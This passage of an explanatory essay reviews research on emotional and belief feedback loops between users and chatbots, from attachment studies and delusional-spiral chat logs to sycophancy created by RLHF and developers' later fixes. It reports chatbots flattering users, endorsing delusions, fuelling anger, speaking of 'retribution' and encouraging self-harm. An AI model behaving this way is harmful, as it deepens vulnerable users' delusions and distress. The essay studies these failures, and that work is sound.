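Not all of the protest was about attachment. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on an analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign against GPT-4o's removal. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment to the model. The study concluded that the collective protest was mainly a reaction to OpenAI forcing users to switch models.

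### Whether these bonds are attachment

Psychologists disagree about what to call such bonds. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents attachment as the framework that explains them. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues are more sceptical in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) sets out the standard the review applied. In classic attachment theory, people want to stay near an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and feel distress when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or using it every day is not enough. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies they examined did not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

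By this standard, the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured counts as separation distress, one of the four functions. Their participants' wish to discuss problems with the assistant between sessions looks a little like the second function. Neither finding shows that anyone used an assistant as a secure base.

The records of the review's original literature search were lost, so the reviewers had to reconstruct their set of studies, which they say is not exhaustive. The review found no proof that these bonds are attachment, but they still could be.

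For contagion, the label may not matter much, since students in the instant-messaging experiment caught a low mood within fifteen minutes.

### Who becomes close to a chatbot

Lonely or distressed people may form closer bonds with chatbots. If so, users with close bonds would be in worse moods than other users even if chatbots had no effect on mood.

The Character.AI survey fits this explanation well. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and disclosed more to them. Among the chats that users shared, 60.8% of those with high disclosure involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and people with such troubles have more to disclose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead to companionship use rather than follow from it.

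Following people over time only partly separates the effects of using a companion from the effects of whatever led them to it. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with those from the year after. Their later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people in comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship, according to HIIT, a Finnish research institute that published the same report. A divorce could lead someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts for a year, and matching people on their earlier posts would not account for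 a divorce that happened after those posts.

Both explanations may be partly right. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions between loneliness and chatbot use. That would be a kind of feedback loop, but it would work through how people spend their time and whom they see, so it could happen even if the chatbot's tone never changed.

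## Conversations that escalate

After weeks of talking to a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they have discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot has become conscious. Their conversations look more like an amplifying loop than any others with assistants. In their chat logs, users and chatbots seem to have drawn each other further into false beliefs. Researchers don't know whether emotion built up in the same way, because they coded what each side claimed to be true and did not track anyone's mood over time.

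### Bing Chat in February 2023

Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, was an early example of escalation. Testers soon posted conversations in which its replies were sulky, argumentative and insulting. During a two-hour exchange with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it sent messages declaring its love for him and urging him to leave his marriage.

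About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to replies in a tone it hadn't intended. It said that in very long sessions the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes responded in the tone of the questions. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't see it. Two days later, it limited users to five exchanges per session.

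Microsoft described the chatbot mirroring users' tone, but a feedback loop also requires the chatbot's tone to affect users. Roose found the conversation unsettling, so his mood did not move towards the love that the chatbot expressed. Many testers were also provoking the chatbot on purpose. The limit on session length does not show which of Microsoft's explanations was right, because a short session keeps both the user's provocations and the chatbot's own strange replies from building up in the model's input.

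### What would count as contagion

An escalation is contagion only if both parties' emotional tone intensifies and each party's tone helps predict the other's next message, beyond what the other's own earlier messages predict. The escalation must also exceed what the user's illness or circumstances would have produced without the assistant.

A user's messages and an assistant's replies can both become more alarmed without a feedback loop between them. Suppose this happens as a user writes through the night that the neighbours are filming the flat. Lack of sleep can worsen fear by itself, and if a strange car keeps stopping outside, the user's fear and the assistant's alarmed replies may both be responses to the car.

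An experiment could separate these causes by switching some users, halfway through, to replies with the same content in a calm tone. If their fear then fell relative to everyone else's, the alarmed tone had been contributing to it. Researchers could try this with everyday worries, but Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical with delusions.

### The *folie à deux* account

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot, without assuming that the chatbot believes anything.

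The process starts when the user interprets an event, for example by suspecting that colleagues went to lunch without them on purpose. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, replies that this does sound deliberate. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, becomes surer, and states the suspicion more firmly in the next message. The model reads the whole conversation before replying, so the suspicion and its own earlier agreement make further agreement more likely.

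The same process can strengthen a user's belief that the chatbot is a caring companion. Users who then see less of other people have less contact with anyone who might disagree. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with mental illness. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence.

This is mainly a theory about belief. On emotion, the team cites the study of chatting and journaling by Heffner's group, in which GPT-4's tone was only correlated with users' happiness.

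To test the theory, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns, each beginning with the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with a given level of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

A user message that was one point more paranoid predicted a chatbot reply that was 0.45 points more paranoid. The corresponding figure for users replying to the chatbot was 0.37 points. Both estimates control for each party's own previous level of paranoia and for how far the conversation had gone.

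The team calls this "bidirectional belief amplification", but influence can also run in both directions in a damped loop, where disturbances die out. In the equations for couples, influence of this strength would make a disturbance grow only if at least about 59% of each party's paranoia carried over from one message to the next. Some conversations did become more paranoid, but the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

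A simulated user also lacks much of what might stop a real user from escalating. It cannot get bored, go to bed, or learn from a colleague that the lunch was a work meeting. It has a persona to maintain, and its "conviction" is only the wording of its next message. The ratings also mix belief with emotion, since "they are plotting against me" expresses both a claim and a fear. The simulation can't show how a person would react, only how GPT-4o-mini continues such a conversation.

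### A spiral without emotion

A belief can also spiral in a user who stays calm. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion with a probability equal to their current belief in it, so a user who is 60% sure of danger says so 60% of the time. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a three-in-five chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if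 necessary.

The user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each report of danger therefore changes the odds like this:

new odds of danger = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

One report of danger raises the user's belief from 50% to 60%, a second raises it to 69%, and a third to 77%. With each increase, the user becomes more likely to voice the fear again, which leads a sycophantic chatbot to provide more confirmation. The belief passes 99% when reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve.

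Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost no users did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply in ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

In the same study, restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the number of spirals, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, though some still spiralled. Warned users were safer with a chatbot that flattered them most of the time than with one that did so occasionally, because frequent flattery is easier to notice. A chatbot that selected true evidence misled warned users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because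 selection is harder to detect.

The simulated user has no other source of information, whereas a real user could ask a doctor. An unwarned user is also "ideal" only in the narrow sense of reasoning correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The simulations with warned users therefore give the stronger result.

Conviction grows in this model even though nobody in it has emotions, so growing conviction in a chat log is not by itself evidence of emotional contagion. Emotion could still speed up such a spiral, because a frightened user might voice the fear more often than their belief warrants and so receive more confirmation of it.

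### Nineteen people's chat logs

The most detailed evidence from real users comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, a version of which OpenAI had withdrawn in 2025 for excessive flattery.

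The team developed 28 codes, such as whether a message endorsed a delusion or claimed that the chatbot was sentient. A version of Google's Gemini 3 applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. In a check of 560 messages, its codes matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time.

About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The team coded more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, although one of the codes for sycophancy covers summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

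None of the codes measures how positive or intense a message's emotion is. The closest code is romantic interest. After a user expressed it, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The chatbot appears to mirror the user's affection, but a shared romantic role-play would produce the same pattern. The figures don't show whether the affection grew with each exchange.

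A few exchanges suggest that chatbots sometimes matched rage as well. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because they believed the company had killed their "AI girlfriend". The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first, and spoke of "retribution" if the user still wanted it afterwards. This reply both matched the user's anger and endorsed the reason for it, so nobody could tell from the log which had more effect.

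One of the 19 participants died by suicide. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

### Who influenced whom

Mehta and colleagues analysed the same people's logs turn by turn to find out whether the user or the assistant was driving the delusions. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time. They separately estimated how much the user influenced the assistant, how much the assistant influenced the user, and how much each influenced their own later messages.

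| Influence | Strength of a single message | Turns until half of it fades | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so an average of 1.09 means the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. The other three averages are too uncertain to rank.

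A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Once a chatbot had started to endorse a delusion, it tended to continue, so the user kept seeing the idea after the effect of their own message had faded. The analysis does not identify whether the user or the chatbot made the first delusional claim in each conversation.

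The model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues treat this as evidence of a feedback loop but acknowledge that it cannot prove causation. If a user works on a theory of physics from nine until midnight and then asks for a recipe, both parties' delusional messages will cluster in those three hours, which may inflate the model's estimate of influence. A worsening illness could have a similar effect over weeks.

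The labels also record only whether a message endorses a delusion. A user who mentions a theory calmly and one who is terrified by it get the same label, so the analysis can't show whether distress or elation rose along with belief.

### Elation and mania

Escalation can be pleasant. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with racing thoughts and little sleep, and it can end in psychosis. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggests that emotional contagion from chatbots could help to cause or prolong mania. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he argues that a chatbot could reinforce a user's elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage hypersexual behaviour and keep the user awake.

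Only the reinforcement of mood counts as contagion here. A chatbot that answers instantly at four in the morning can also make a user's mania worse by keeping them from sleeping, even if its tone is flat.

Østergaard tested the idea on the free version of ChatGPT while pretending to be at least mildly manic. By its third reply, the chatbot was praising the user's dedication to work and family and asking how they planned to celebrate. Later it wrote, "let's rock and roll then!" and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets.

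This was a single conversation, and Østergaard concedes that he set out to prove a point and may have led the chatbot on. It illustrates how an excited user can change the assistant's tone, but it can't show the assistant's effect on the user, because the user's mania was an act.

When Østergaard stopped pretending and asked ChatGPT whether it could see the problem, it agreed that it might amplify an elevated mood. This is also weak evidence, because the question was leading.

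Elation is still worth treating separately from distress. The positive offset that tends to lift a gloomy user almost disappears for an elated one, as it did in the conversations Heffner's group studied. A cheerful assistant therefore does little to bring an elated user back down, and its steady cheer could help keep the user's mood high even in a damped loop.

Energy matters here as well as valence. In Anthropic's study of Claude, the model matched an excited user's happiness but became calmer. A reply like that might slow a manic user down, whereas the replies Østergaard received matched the user's energy.

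### Newer models in old conversations

Two tests published in August 2026 examined how more recent models respond as a conversation becomes delusional. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to judge that reply. They then went back to the original transcript and repeated this at the user's next message.

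The original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, 86% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the newer replies with the original ones exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o on these excerpts, it showed delusional behaviour only 50% of the time. GPT-5.4's 16% is still a large improvement on that fairer baseline.

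Moore and colleagues found that longer conversation histories made the chatbot's replies worse. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the chatbot's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and its rate of expressing attachment to the user by about 6. These increases held after they accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation. With 350 extra messages, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30%. Microsoft had noticed a similar problem with long sessions in 2023.

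For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The invented user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moved gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas involving the AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated each reply.

| Models | First suggested a mental health problem | Days on which they advised a break from the chatbot |
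|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

The four models that never suggested a problem became more emotionally supportive as the user's messages grew more disturbed, while continuing to engage with the delusional ideas. This pattern is uncertain because the raters agreed poorly about emotional support. If it is right, these models comforted the user and did not become paranoid in tone, though a comforting reply can still sustain a delusion.

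Models that recognised the problem early did not always respond best either. Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill too soon, withdrawing, and offering almost no emotional support. Claude Opus 4.5 also advised a break on most days, but offered much more support. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

Neither test contains a feedback loop. In both, the user's next message was the same whatever the model wrote, so a reply could not calm the user or upset them further. The tests measure how an escalating user and a growing conversation history affect the assistant. Developers have since released newer models.

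### What selected cases can establish

A few well-documented cases show that long conversations can accompany a serious escalation of belief, and that chatbots have taken an active part. These cases don't show how often this happens. Moore and colleagues excluded chat logs with no sign of delusions, so every participant in their study showed signs of them.

Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a loop look stronger than it was. If users' moods and beliefs drifted up and down at random and chatbots had no effect, researchers who collected only the conversations that ended in a crisis would still find that most of them had got worse beforehand. They would miss users who had the same odd idea, talked it over with a chatbot and forgot about it. Conversations that end in a crisis are therefore compatible with the finding that the average conversation is damped.

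Chandra and colleagues write that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, and they cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. The project is a support group and hears mainly from people who seek it out, so its count can't be used to estimate how common these spirals are.

Hospital records come closer to covering a defined population. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study led by Østergaard that screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The study found several cases in which chatbots appeared to have worsened delusions, and possibly mania or suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues report that 38 patients showed signs of possible harm. Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give the risk, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot and staff may not have asked those who did. Even where a doctor noted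 that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT, ChatGPT may not have made the delusions worse.

Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports that a 2026 review of this kind of evidence in *JMIR Mental Health* links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. The review draws on existing research, so it has the same uncertainty about how often these harms occur.

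Companies that run chatbots could get a much better estimate of how often conversations escalate. They could randomly sample conversations in which a user voices an implausible belief or strong emotion, and follow each one from the point where that first happens, including those that settle down. If users agreed to give short, private mood ratings along the way, the companies could also see whether emotion rose with belief, or whether some users grew more certain without feeling any different.

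## How training on users' reactions sets the assistant's tone

The slow loop runs through training, where some users' reactions can change how the assistant answers everyone. Post-training led one model to flatter users and feed their anger, and left another more subdued. Public evidence that users' reactions contributed exists only for the first model.

### From a click to a new tone

The loop begins when a user reacts to a reply, such as by clicking thumbs-up or picking the better of two answers. The developer collects these reactions, often along with ratings from paid reviewers, and uses them to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a reply. The developer then trains the assistant to give the kinds of replies that the reward model scores highly. Users' reactions to the updated assistant can then be used in the next round of training.

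Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far this process can stretch a small preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for it.) In the simplest case, where all validating replies earn one score and all other replies earn another, their equations reduce to:

new odds of validation = old odds × (odds that raters prefer validation)^β

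The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, as against keeping the model close to what it was.

Suppose users complain about a colleague, and 30% of the model's replies describe their anger as justified. Raters prefer these validating replies to the others 55% of the time, or at odds of 55 to 45. Suppose also that validating replies echo the user's anger and score −2 for valence, while the others score +2.

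| Strength of training (β) | Replies that validate | Average tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 34% | +0.6 |
| 5 | 54% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 76% | −1.0 |

Raters were almost evenly split between calm replies and replies that validate the anger, yet after strong training three quarters of replies validate it. Even users who would have preferred a calm reply mostly get one that validates their anger. Two rounds of training at strength 5, with the second starting from the first round's model, have the same effect as one round at strength 10.

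The raters' preference stays at 55% throughout this drift, so there is no feedback yet. A loop would form if the new tone changed what users prefer. People who get used to validation might want more of it, which would speed up the drift, or they might tire of it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm assistants lost much of their advantage in engagement, which hints that people tire of it. Nobody seems to have followed users' preferences through several generations of a model.

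Publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those questions, agreeing with the user more often, and less sycophantic on the rest. The test covered factual mistakes, so it doesn't show how often reward models favour emotional validation.

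The effect of ratings probably depends on who gives them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, since that person holds the belief being discussed. In a chat app, the person who gives a thumbs-up is always the person who wrote the message. A user who is furious with a colleague is therefore judging whether the assistant was right to take their side.

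*Who's in Charge?* (2026) supports this concern. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, which users often sought and then built on. Users also rated potentially distorting conversations more favourably than average. This is a correlation, and people who seek agreement may simply rate generously when they get it. But a developer who trained on those ratings without correcting them would be rewarding potentially distorting conversations.

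To correct this, Shapira and colleagues propose deducting points for agreeing with a false belief. In the example above, taking 0.20 points off every validating reply would keep validation at 30%, however strong the training. But agreement is hard to detect reliably. When users are angry at a colleague, the developer would also have to decide which validating replies are mistakes, because the colleague may have behaved badly.

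### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

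The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unknown how much they contributed. It also gave no figures for how often the model fueled anger, or whether users became angrier as a result. The episode is good evidence that training can change a widely used assistant's tone within one update, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the change.

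Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, whose approval had also been used as a reward in training.

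The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

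Users' clicks, which record whether someone liked one reply, helped cause the problem. Users' reports after several days with the model were more informative and helped end it.

A new model can also pick up its tone from an older model's replies. OpenAI says that before using reward signals, it trains a model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. If an existing model is too agreeable and nobody edits its replies, the new model may start out agreeable as well.

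### Training for warmth alone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can make an assistant warmer without making it more agreeable. They had a model rewrite chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The training set was small, with 1,617 conversations according to the team's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

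The warmer models made more factual mistakes. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised them by these amounts:

| Type of question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the "10 to 30" points given in the abstract. When the user added a sentence expressing sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Expressing anger or happiness made no detectable difference to the gap.

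Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed.

To check whether the extra training itself had raised the error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

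Tone and validation are different, but they changed together in these models, perhaps partly because of how the training text was rewritten. The rewriting aimed for "validating language" as well as empathy and informal language, so the training partly taught the models to validate. A version that was friendly without validating might have lost less accuracy. But friendliness and validation probably tend to occur together in text written by people, which would make them hard to separate in training.

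The study used replies rewritten by researchers instead of users' reactions, so it covers only part of the slow loop. Its results still suggest that if users reward warmth, they could also get more agreement from the assistant, and that accuracy would fall most for sad users.

### Expressed distress in Gemma

Training can also produce a tone that few people would choose. Google's Gemini chatbot drew attention in 2025 for calling itself a failure when it couldn't finish a task. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) examines this behaviour in nine models, including Gemini and Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models.

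The researchers repeatedly rejected the model's answers. In the longest test, they gave it an unsolvable number puzzle and rejected seven answers in a row with neutral messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Other tests used ordinary questions, or rejections that were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration.

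In the longest test, more than 70% of conversations with the largest Gemma model reached a score of 5 or more, which the team counted as high. The figure was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth. Its most extreme replies included strings of sad faces and statements that it was breaking down. Gemini's replies were more coherent but harshly self-critical.

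The user's messages stayed neutral, so contagion from the user can't explain that rise. The model was responding to failure, and its own earlier self-criticism remained in its input. In the couples equations, this would correspond to a high carry-over, and Gemma's tone does seem to have persisted from one turn to the next. The user's wording had some effect, since Gemma's average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2 when the researchers added reassuring sentences. But some of those sentences told the model that it was naturally calm, so they were instructions as much as reassurance.

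To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after post-training: Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Models without post-training don't reliably answer as assistants, so the researchers gave each model the start of a reply and let it continue. They took these openings from Gemma's frustrated replies, paraphrased them to remove Gemma's style, and cut them off either before or just as the emotion appeared.

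The three families were broadly similar before post-training, which made Gemma express more frustration and the other two less. When the starting text was still neutral, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The researchers had no access to Google's training details, so they could not say which part of post-training was responsible. Their results contain no evidence that users had rewarded despair. They could not run the comparison on Gemini because Google does not release its weights.

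Training the model only to imitate calm replies had failed, but a very small amount of training on pairs of replies fixed most of the problem. The team paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles, then used direct preference optimisation to make the calm reply in each pair more likely and the frustrated one less likely. The share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to other kinds of question and to hostile users, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding.

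The fix prevented spirals better than it ended them. When the researchers started the model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

The researchers also worried that such training might only hide an emotion-like state, which could still influence the model's behaviour. In Gemma, internal measures of negative emotion fell along with expressed negative emotion, but the researchers cautioned that this may not hold for more capable models.

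As the 280 pairs show, a small amount of preference data can change an assistant's tone. Researchers chose those pairs to favour calm, whereas training on users' clicks favours whatever users happened to like.

### How post-training changed Claude's emotion vectors

In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar comparison between the model before post-training and the finished assistant. Just before each model replied, they measured its emotion vectors, which track the tone of the coming reply.

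Post-training strengthened the vectors for quiet, inward emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy". It weakened those for expressive emotions, both pleasant ("playful", "exuberant") and unpleasant ("spiteful"). The changes followed nearly the same pattern for neutral and emotionally charged questions (correlation 0.90), but were somewhat larger for the charged ones. Post-training therefore seems to have mostly shifted the assistant's general emotional baseline, with a smaller change in how it responds to particular users.

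Some of the largest changes were in the model's replies to gushing users. One message called the model the wisest AI the user had ever met and "basically perfect". Before post-training, the model replied that it was flattered, though not perfect. Afterwards, it said that the praise wasn't accurate and made it "a bit uncomfortable". The user's delight had less effect on the assistant's tone after post-training.

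The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after training, which other evidence supports. It doesn't show how much of the shift came from users' ratings rather than Anthropic's own rules. A gloomier set point in the assistant could also leave users gloomier, as it does in the couples equations. But the vectors don't measure how the text reads, and the same reply may sound sober to a boastful user and kind to a grieving one.

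### What developers have changed for distressed users

Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have trained their models more deliberately for conversations with distressed users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that drew on more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers and rated replies. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to acknowledge distress, calm the conversation and point to human help without endorsing unfounded beliefs. In OpenAI's example, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the user's fear but states plainly that no aircraft can do this.

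The company tested the update on difficult conversations and had a program judge how often the replies followed its guidelines:

| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in real use. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on how an assistant should answer someone in distress.

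OpenAI had earlier named long conversations as a weak point of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one response, "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and can use in later chats. On tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI uses memory here to make the assistant more careful rather than more attuned to the user's mood. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when danger emerges from the wider context.

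Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it had added a small model to Claude's app to scan conversations for signs of suicide risk and trigger a banner with helplines. In tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

Anthropic has also changed how it uses reactions. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of personal-guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic more often when users pushed back (18%, against 9% when they didn't), and they pushed back most when discussing relationships. Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios based on these patterns, had the model in training produce two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude judge which reply better followed the company's written principles.

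The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, in a test using real conversations that users had shared by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic notes that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data because much else changed between the two models. Still, this training design uses the clicks to help find failures and the principles to choose between replies, which weakens the link between what users like and what the model learns.

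These figures show that replies came closer to the developers' own standards, mostly on cases the developers had picked because they were hard. None of them measures how users felt afterwards.

### What the law requires

Some governments now require companion services to respond to certain emotional states. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a user expresses them, the service must refer the user to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. New York has required a similar procedure since November 2025.

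In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would impose broader duties on providers of humanlike companion services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

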